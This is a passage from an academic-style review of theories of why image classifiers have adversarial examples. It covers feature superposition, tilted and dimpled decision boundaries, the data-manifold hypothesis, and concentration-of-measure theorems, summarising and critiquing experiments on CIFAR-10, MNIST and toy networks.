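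The formula applies to only two classes at a time. In this example, the attack raises class 2's logit faster than class 1's, so a larger step could change the prediction to class 2 instead. Stevinson and colleagues note that a targeted attack may have to deal with these additional class boundaries.

### What the toy networks show

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could recalculate the correct class after every attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

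They first compared the changes PGD found with those the formula predicts. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions gave 0. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the logit gap is exactly W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), whether or not the features overlap.

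Removing the compression is a better test. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions settled at right angles to each other and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension, and the table gives the robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.2.

| Bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
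|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100%, probably because of ordinary errors or because the attack changed the correct class of some inputs. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't explain the whole trend, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

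### Why attacks transfer between toy networks

Superposition could also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks arrange features that are often active together so that they interfere less. Strong correlations in the data would then lead separately trained networks towards the same arrangement. They tested this with three kinds of data, comparing 45 pairs of networks for each.

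| Correlations in the data | Share of attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Each class active together with one partner | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle active together | 98% |

They also proved that two networks have the same best attacks if one network's feature directions are a rotation of the other's. The proof is narrow because rotating both the stored directions and the ones used for reading leaves every logit unchanged, so the two networks compute the same function and must share their attacks. The more interesting finding, from the experiment, is that correlations in the data can bring separately trained networks close to this situation.

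This may not hold for very accurate image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was close to 100%. The class directions were roughly evenly spaced, but their order changed each time the researchers repeated the training. If attacks transfer between such networks, a shared arrangement of the classes isn't the reason, though shared features in earlier layers might be.

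### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers and trained them on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they used the gradients at the original image to calculate how strongly the pixel change pushed each class's logit. They compared these values with the pattern that the class directions predict, w_c · (w_k − w_j), leaving out the original and target classes because the attack is bound to affect them. The table gives the average correlation between the calculated and predicted patterns, along with accuracy under a PGD attack of two brightness levels.

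| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts. With ResNet-50, it also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 94%. But some of the high correlation at two dimensions comes from the setup itself. To a first approximation, both patterns are projections of a shift in the bottleneck onto the same class directions. A successful attack has to move roughly from the original class towards the target, and two dimensions leave little choice of direction.

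The last column is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. If crowding in the bottleneck caused most of the vulnerability, accuracy under attack should have risen sharply when the bottleneck had room for all ten classes. It rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that vulnerability isn't caused only by low capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with width. That argument is sound, but the figures also show that a wide network is just as easy to attack when the measured link with interference is weak.

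Crowding can occur without a deliberate bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, which means that attacks followed the class directions more closely. The researchers suggest that weight decay, a common technique, may create vulnerability, but the higher correlation does not show that attacks succeeded more often.

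A bottleneck before the last layer controls superposition only at that point, so superposition in earlier layers could still make the wide networks fragile. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis tested the reverse direction by making networks robust and measuring superposition. They began with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct all 100. These networks have no classes, so an attack's success is measured by how much it increases the reconstruction error. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters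 as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

Nobody can yet count the true features of a large network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. Gorton and Lewis expected it to do worse when the layer contains more superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with different levels of adversarial training, and the more robust networks gave lower reconstruction errors. (The layer widths they report, 256 to 2,048, match ResNet-50 and not a standard ResNet-18, so some detail of the set-up may be wrong.)

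There is at least one other possible explanation for the lower error, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none. Robust training may concentrate the activations in fewer dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder could then reconstruct them more easily even if no features overlapped.

They also counted the active autoencoder features, and PGD increased the count more in the deeper layers, from 36 to 40 in the first layer and from 126 to 351 in the last stage. The fast gradient sign method raised the count in the last stage only from 126 to 128, so attacks don't always activate many more features there. *Line of Sight* (2025) found a pattern similar to PGD's in a model that answers questions about images. Attacks changed hundreds of autoencoder features, and the ones that changed most had no apparent connection with the attacker's goal. Interference would produce this pattern, but so might an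 autoencoder applied to activations unlike any in its training data.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. He tested this on the same kind of toy network, using 30 strong features with values up to 6 and 70 weak ones with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

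This result follows almost directly from the design. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 or more, which is at least five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. An attacker could overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping them did little to help a network trained under attack. In real images, a pattern can be fragile without being weak in this sense.

If Elimadi's account also holds for image classifiers, ResNet-18 could become more robust and less crowded together even if crowding never caused the fragility, because dropping fragile features would have both effects. To test whether crowding causes fragility, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real network without changing its features, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this.

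Some kinds of robustness may require little change in the features. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compared an ordinary vision transformer with versions trained to cope with blur or noise. It measured how similar each network's autoencoder features were for clean and corrupted images, and the similarity was nearly the same for all the networks. Blur and noise are much easier to withstand than an attack, so training on attacked images may still make a difference.

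## Do adversarial examples leave the set of realistic images?

The photographs a classifier learns from fill very little of pixel space. An image with every pixel value picked at random looks like static. Many researchers therefore suppose that realistic images lie on or near a data manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. On this view, an adversarial example fools the classifier because it lies off the surface, in a region where the classifier had no training images.

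A sheet of paper floating flat in the middle of a room can stand for the set of realistic images. Every training image is a point on the paper, with cats at one end and dogs at the other. The classifier has to divide the room in two, but the training images only determine where the dividing wall cuts the paper. An upright wall across the middle would work, and so would a wall that cuts the paper along the same line but leans until it is almost parallel to the paper. Each point on the paper gets the same label from either wall, but with the leaning wall, a small step up or down from the paper can reach the other side.

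Real images lie near a lower-dimensional subspace of pixel space, but not exactly in it. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variation between images. For MNIST, it was 153 of 784. The other directions still contain some variation.

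### The tilted boundary

The leaning board is Tanay and Griffin's alternative to the linear explanation. Suppose the boundary meets the sheet at an angle α, and an image on the sheet is a distance a from the line where they meet. The shortest distance from the image to the boundary is then

distance = a sin α

Suppose realistic images form a flat sheet, and a cat image is a distance a from the decision boundary, measured along the sheet. If the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, the shortest distance to it is also a. If the boundary meets the sheet at a smaller angle α, the shortest distance is a sin α. With a = 5 and α = 3°, this is only 0.26, close to the 0.25 within which Paiton and colleagues found a crossing for almost every CIFAR-10 image on an ordinary network. The shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary, so it leaves the sheet at 87° and moves the image 0.26 off the sheet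 but only 0.014 along it. This would explain why the changes look meaningless, since the cat image barely moves towards the dog images.

Tilting the boundary does not reduce accuracy if the data do not vary in the direction of the tilt, and reduces it very little if they vary slightly. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the variance in that direction is a million times smaller than in the direction that separates the classes. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° away from upright changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but it cuts the distance from a point on the sheet to the boundary to about a sixth.

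Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They took their toy images, in which one half was noise and the other was black or white, and replaced 5% of each class with pure noise. A linear classifier allowed to misclassify some training images stayed within 3° of the best direction. One that had to fit every image tilted 87° away from it, because it used accidental differences between the noise images to separate them. The changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

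Tanay and Griffin found the same with MNIST 3s and 7s when they varied the regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every training image exactly. With strong regularisation, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary was 4° from the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, it was 83° away. Test error was lowest in between, so tilting the boundary beyond that point made the classifier both less accurate and easier to fool. They suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples for a similar reason, but did not test this.

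### The dimpled manifold

A flat boundary works only if the classes lie neatly apart. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a curved boundary for classes that are mixed together. Imagine cats and dogs spread over a sheet of paper like the squares of a chessboard. Separating them with upright walls would take many sharp corners. Their boundary runs close to the whole sheet, with shallow bends, or dimples, that take it just below the cats and just above the dogs.

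The model divides training into a fast "clinging" phase, in which the boundary approaches the sheet, and a slower "dimpling" phase, in which it bends around the training images. Images on the wrong side of the boundary pull it toward the sheet, whether it starts above or below. Shamir and colleagues compare this to hammering a thin sheet of metal into shape.

If the score changes steeply as an image leaves the sheet, shallow dimples are enough to give confident answers. Under this model, attacks should therefore be short and nearly perpendicular to the sheet, so they should not resemble the target class. Adversarial training should deepen the dimples, which lengthens the path off the sheet but leaves the path along it about the same. Attacks on robust networks should then contain more recognisable features of the target class. This fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that images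 generated to be classified as a particular animal by a very robust network sometimes looked like that animal.

Shamir and colleagues first trained small networks on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. They could plot the boundary in both cases, and it moved close to the data before bending around the points. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the boundary clinging to the image manifold, but the distance was already small before training, and it doesn't show whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

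They also measured the direction of attacks on real images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to the code move the rebuilt image in directions that lie roughly along the nearby manifold. The table gives the share of an attack's length that lay along these directions, and the average ℓ2 length of attacks with and without restrictions on their direction.

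| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Share of attack along manifold | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Share for a random direction | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Length of unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Length of attack along manifold | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Length of attack off manifold | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |

Attacks restricted to directions off the manifold of realistic images were almost as short as unrestricted attacks, while attacks along the manifold had to be about four to six times as long. But the manifold has so few dimensions that almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to it. The attacks were closer to perpendicular than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly.

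The attack lengths add little further evidence. If the score is roughly linear near the image, restricting an attack to the manifold makes it longer by a factor of 1 divided by the unrestricted attack's share along the manifold. The predicted factors are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, and the measured ones were 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give 7, 4.9 and 6.5. We would therefore expect roughly these measurements even if the boundary had no special relationship with the manifold.

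The approximate manifold was also crude, lying farther from the real photographs than the adversarial examples do. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt version was 7.88, or 26 times the length of a typical attack. Another error figure in the paper implies a distance of about 0.55, which is still longer than the attack.

The comparison to a sheet in a room has another weakness, because there is only one direction off the sheet, while CIFAR-10 has thousands of directions off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues expect the boundaries between different pairs of classes to lie in roughly perpendicular directions, but that cannot account for all 50 of the crossings that Paiton and colleagues found around each image. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why attacks transfer between networks, though they hope that the common shape of the manifold will explain it.

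### What can be proved for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues proved part of the picture for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

The sign of the score N(x) gives the class, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. The data lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Each training step adds multiples of training images to wᵢ, so the change also lies in the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the score of images in the subspace, but it affects the score when an attacker moves an image out of it.

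Suppose ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace, and k of the m hidden units are active for an image. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions lie outside the subspace, this is 0.47. If the score changed linearly, an image with a score of 1 would then be at most about 2 from the boundary. By comparison, an image with 3,072 values of size 1 has a length of about 55.

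A large gradient does not guarantee that a perturbation will cross the decision boundary, because the gradient may change along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved separately that moving in a single direction, or its opposite, crosses the boundary from every image in the subspace. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units. With 3,072 inputs, it allows at most eight hidden units, which they regard as a limitation of their proof technique.

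The explanation suggests two remedies, which are to start with smaller weights or to use weight decay, which shrinks the leftover weights a little at every step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks that left the subspace had to be longer, while the length of attacks within it hardly changed. This is good evidence that leftover weights matter when the data doesn't vary at all in some directions.

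The boundary of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier never tilted in a direction completely empty of training data, because the classifier's weights were a combination of the training images. A neural network can have weights in such directions because its initial weights are random. But photographs probably leave few directions completely empty, so training will change the weights in most directions. Weight decay, which shrinks weights left over from initialization, is already common, and networks that use it are still fragile. So leftover weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved manifolds open.

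### Experiments with known manifolds

Generating the images with a program avoids having to guess where the manifold lies. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. After a pixel attack, they searched for the nearest image that these transformations could produce from the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. But a random change to a 784-pixel image would do much the same, because the transformations have only six dimensions and the change would have only about 9% of its length along them.

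In a more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images of letters. They attacked each network by changing pixels and, separately, by changing the letter's position, shape or size within the manifold. With more training images, test error and the success of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success of the pixel attack hardly changed. They found a similar pattern on handwritten characters and, less clearly, on Fashion-MNIST, where they used generators to approximate the manifold.

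They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind that a test set also reveals, while pixel attacks exploit a weakness that more data of the same kind does not fix. The pixel budget of 0.3 was large, so the success rate may have been too close to 100% to vary much. But on face photographs they also measured the average size of the change needed to fool the network, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

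In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) took this approach much further. Their program turned a list of 1,200 random numbers into a 60 × 60 image of a curve. The classifier had to decide whether the curve crossed itself, which the program could check. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, using each one once, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new images.

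The network's ordinary errors were mostly on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by how far they had to change an image's list of numbers before its true class changed. Only 6% of test images were within 0.01875 of this boundary, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong. For many of those errors near the boundary, the change in class was hard to see.

Pixel attacks still reduced accuracy to 12.86% with changes of ℓ2 length 0.15, which were very hard to see. They worked about as well on easy images as on hard ones. The network never processed the same training image twice, so it could not memorise accidental details of a small training set. This is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting causes the problem in deep networks.

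Kindermans and Staats then attacked the list of numbers instead of the pixels, so that every altered image was one the program could still produce. They recalculated the true class after each attack. The most damaging of the nine attack sizes they tried left accuracy at 94.8%, an error rate of about 5%, compared with 87% under the pixel attack. The images the network still misclassified tended to be closer to the true boundary and looked ambiguous. Larger changes were not more effective because they often changed the true class or made the curve easier to classify.

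The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the training images so that training would include images off the original manifold. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, or 32 times the length of the pixel attack. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, so the noise prevented about 92% of the errors. This is the strongest evidence for the manifold explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the fragility almost disappeared. However, the noise could also have made the network less sensitive in every direction, so the result does not rule out other explanations.

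Noise training was harder to apply to larger images. At 120 × 120 pixels, a change of the same size per pixel reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with noise had helped much less. Kindermans and Staats expect that a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still produce classifiers with adversarial examples.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

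Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that leaving the manifold only partly explains why adversarial examples fool classifiers. They compared PGD on pixels with PGD on a generator's latent code. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, pixel attack | Ordinary network, latent attack | Adversarially trained, pixel attack | Adversarially trained, latent attack |
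|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but for ordinary networks the table supports this only on CIFAR-10, by just two percentage points. The sizes of the two attacks are also not comparable, because one limits changes to pixels and the other limits changes to a latent code. The researchers relied on the generator to keep the image in its original class, but in earlier tests with human judges, generators often failed to do this.

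Adversarial training on pixel attacks gave little protection against latent ones, and vice versa, so the two weaknesses seem largely separate. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained on latent attacks had only 3.21% accuracy under the pixel attack. Training on both kinds gave about 96% accuracy under each attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it gave only 49.77% under the pixel attack and 28.54% under the latent attack.

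In a second comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave two attacks the same ℓ2 budget but restricted one to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a class vary most, and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack, 22% under the second, and 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. Small perturbations can therefore cross decision boundaries in either set of directions, and an attacker does not need the directions in which photographs hardly vary.

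This result seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, who found that CIFAR-10 attacks along the manifold had to be about six times as long. But their manifold had 128 dimensions and this one had 500. The extra dimensions give the attacker more directions to choose from, and some may add patterns that no realistic image contains. So whether an attack counts as on-manifold can depend on how many dimensions the researchers give the manifold.

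### The problem of checking real photographs

Better image generators have not removed this difficulty. Diffusion models make convincing pictures, so researchers can use them as a substitute for the manifold of realistic images. But tests by Collins and colleagues and by Fazlija and colleagues showed that their pictures can still contain an ordinary pixel attack or look modified to people.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that the off-manifold parts of an attack exploit peculiarities of one network and do not transfer to others. It tries to suppress those parts with simple operations, such as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels. These operations remove fine detail, which can be realistic, and can leave unrealistic coarse patterns in place. Better transfer after these operations would therefore not prove that the attack had stayed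 on the manifold.

Nobody can directly check whether an image belongs to the manifold of natural photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort images differently and that compression adds errors. Two photographs of the same cat could easily differ by more than the one or two brightness levels an attack needs. An adversarial version of a real photograph might therefore lie off the manifold, or it might be an extremely unlikely photograph that a camera could have taken.

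## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In the explanations so far, adversarial examples result from flaws in the classifier, namely a tilted boundary, overlapping features or leftover weights. They could instead result from properties of pixel space itself. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, every classifier has an error or a class boundary close to almost every image. If photographs met those assumptions, nobody could build a robust classifier.

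### Concentration of measure

The theorems rely on a property called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set of reasonable size.

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere covers half the surface, and moving its edge south by 0.1 raises that share to 55%. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the same move leaves less than one part in seven million of the surface uncovered. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 0.018. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

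Among all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when it expands. This fact, an isoperimetric inequality, means the result holds for sets of any shape. Smaller sets only have to expand slightly farther to cover most of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, half of all points lie within about 0.04 of any set that covers 1% of the sphere, and 99% lie within about 0.08, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. If a classifier's errors covered 1% of the sphere, almost every point would be close to an error.

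### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this effect with artificial data. Their points lay on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier had to name the sphere. They proved that if it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

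Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

They then trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack that kept each point on its own sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a limit of about 0.23, so the network was fairly close to the best possible. Doubling that limit would take an error rate of about one in 10²⁵. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. All these errors lay on the data manifold.

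The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero. A boundary at radius 1.15 separates the spheres perfectly, and a network that squares its hidden activations learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training points. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no errors in 20 million tests but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a feature of this data that would allow near-perfect accuracy even under attack, although training standard networks to be robust on the spheres is extremely difficult in high dimensions.

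### Any classifier that makes errors

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated space. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the space that can lie further than b from a set covering at least half of it. They proved that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

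Suppose, for contradiction, that at most half of the inputs lie within b of an error, and let S be the remaining inputs, which are all further than b from every error. Since S covers at least half the space, all but a share α(b) of the space lies within b of S. The errors cover more than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S.

A second expansion raises the share from half to nearly all. In normal Lévy families, which include the sphere and the cube with evenly spread points, α(b) falls so fast that the change needed shrinks as 1/√n relative to the size of the space.

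Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, which counts a perturbed input as adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it. Their theorem, like the spheres result, therefore doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. They also left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

### The unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that applies even to perfect classifiers. It concerns images in the cube of pixel values from 0 to 1, and it makes two assumptions about a class. The classifier must assign at most half of the cube to that class, and the probability density of the class must never exceed some number U, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another class's region, with probability at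 least

1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The printed theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is about 0.993. A change of length 1 is small for a CIFAR-10 image. The usual limit allows changes of length up to 1.74, and two random points in that cube are about 22.6 apart.

But a class with U = 1 fills the whole cube evenly, so any other class would overlap with it and no classifier could be accurate. A better example has two classes that each fill one half of the cube, which gives U = 2 and a probability of 0.986. A perfect classifier is possible here, and nearly every image still lies within a distance of 1 from its boundary. But the true class changes at the same boundary, so the classifier is still correct when an attacker moves an image across it. With photographs, though, changes this small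 rarely alter the true class.

The result also depends on how we measure the change. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match the weak ℓ∞ formula, so a better proof could not improve it much. Their result is strong for attacks that change a few values by any amount. With U = 2, changing 150 of 3,072 values would be enough for at least 99.7% of images.

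The theorem would not apply to a classifier that could answer "don't know" outside small regions around each class, but an attacker could still make such a classifier useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs don't fill the cube evenly, so Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a more realistic assumption. They supposed that a generator makes every image from a code of d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, meaning that moving the code by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share that an attacker can push into another class with a change of size η is at least

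1 − √(π/2) exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L is 1 and images are about as long as their codes, a typical image has length √d, so the change is about 20% of the image's length when d = 100 but only 2% when d = 10,000. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. The relative size of the change depends instead on d, the number of independent ways in which the images can vary.

Concentration in the latent space limits how far codes can lie from a class boundary, and the boundary's shape determines whether a classifier reaches that limit. Fawzi and colleagues showed that linear boundaries in the generator's latent space are the most robust. For comparison, they divided the latent space into a checkerboard, with neighbouring cells in different classes. In a 100-dimensional latent space, this puts at least 99.4% of codes within 0.05 of the other class. A single flat boundary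 through the centre puts only 4% of codes that close. A boundary that is flat in latent space can be strongly curved in pixel space, because the generator bends it.

The altered images in this theorem are still ones the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that attacks that leave the generator's set of images need not be much shorter. If a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make, the shortest successful attack of any kind is at least half as long as the shortest one that stays within the set.

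Their theorem also gives a possible reason for transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, then for at least 73% of images, some change of size 2L alters both classifiers' outputs. This proves only that shared changes of that size exist, but real attacks that transfer are usually far smaller.

On CIFAR-10, with a generator that uses 100 random numbers, the theorem implies that at least a quarter of images can change class with a perturbation of 10% of the image's length. For an ordinary Wide ResNet, the measured perturbation for the most fragile quarter was 0.02%, which is 500 times smaller. Adversarial training raised it to 0.2%. Fawzi and colleagues think their smoothness estimate makes the limit too high, but the gap is so large that the limit explains little of the fragility of real networks.

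The theorem holds for every classifier, including a person. So if small changes to a photograph don't fool people, photographs cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

### How a robust classifier could exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, were prompted by human vision to ask which kinds of data allow a robust classifier. They proved that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small part of the space. Nearly all of that class's images must fit into a set of volume at most C exp(−nε), where ε is the size of change the classifier withstands and C is the volume of the region it assigns to the class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

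Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary. An image is safe from perturbations of size up to ε only if it lies at least ε inside its class region. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the points at least 0.01 from its surface form a ball of radius 0.99, with only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the original volume. Images spread evenly through the region would almost all be within 0.01 of the boundary. A robust classifier is possible only if the images are concentrated in the small interior.

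Small volume isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that few images of one class lie within 2ε of the small sets that hold the others. When both conditions hold, a classifier can assign each small set, and everything within ε of it, to its class.

They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies in a cap that extends 0.1 from a pole, spread evenly by distance from the pole, and the second covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of the first class has no upper limit at the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues no longer guarantees adversarial examples. A flat boundary along the edge of the cap is robust, since a change of 0.01 can carry only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across it. High dimension helps the defender here because concentration of measure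 puts nearly all of the second class around the equator, far from the boundary.

Pal and colleagues proved that robust classifiers exist in such cases, but not that anyone can find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes problems for which a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class that learn from averages over the data. The text also concludes that concentration of measure alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

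### How concentrated are real images?

In an early test on MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore doesn't require a network with an error rate of about 1% to have errors this close. However, the constructed set didn't match the errors of any real network, so the result shows only that such large distances are geometrically possible.

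In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues turned this check into a general method. They searched for sets that contain a given share of the images and grow as little as possible when expanded by the attack budget. Each set could be the error region of some classifier, so its growth estimates the best robustness that concentration allows. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the sets increase together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best trained networks were in most cases far less robust than the estimated limit.

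*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated the concentration of the image distribution more tightly by searching among flat-sided regions, and ruled it out as the reason nobody has found robust networks. Some other property of the images could still limit robustness. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels, which the earlier estimates ignored.

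### The same pictures at different resolutions

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether dimension itself makes classifiers easier to attack by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, but the results for adversarially trained networks followed the theorem. CIFAR-10 networks were also far more vulnerable than networks for 56 × 56 MNIST digits, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the complexity of the images, not to their dimension.

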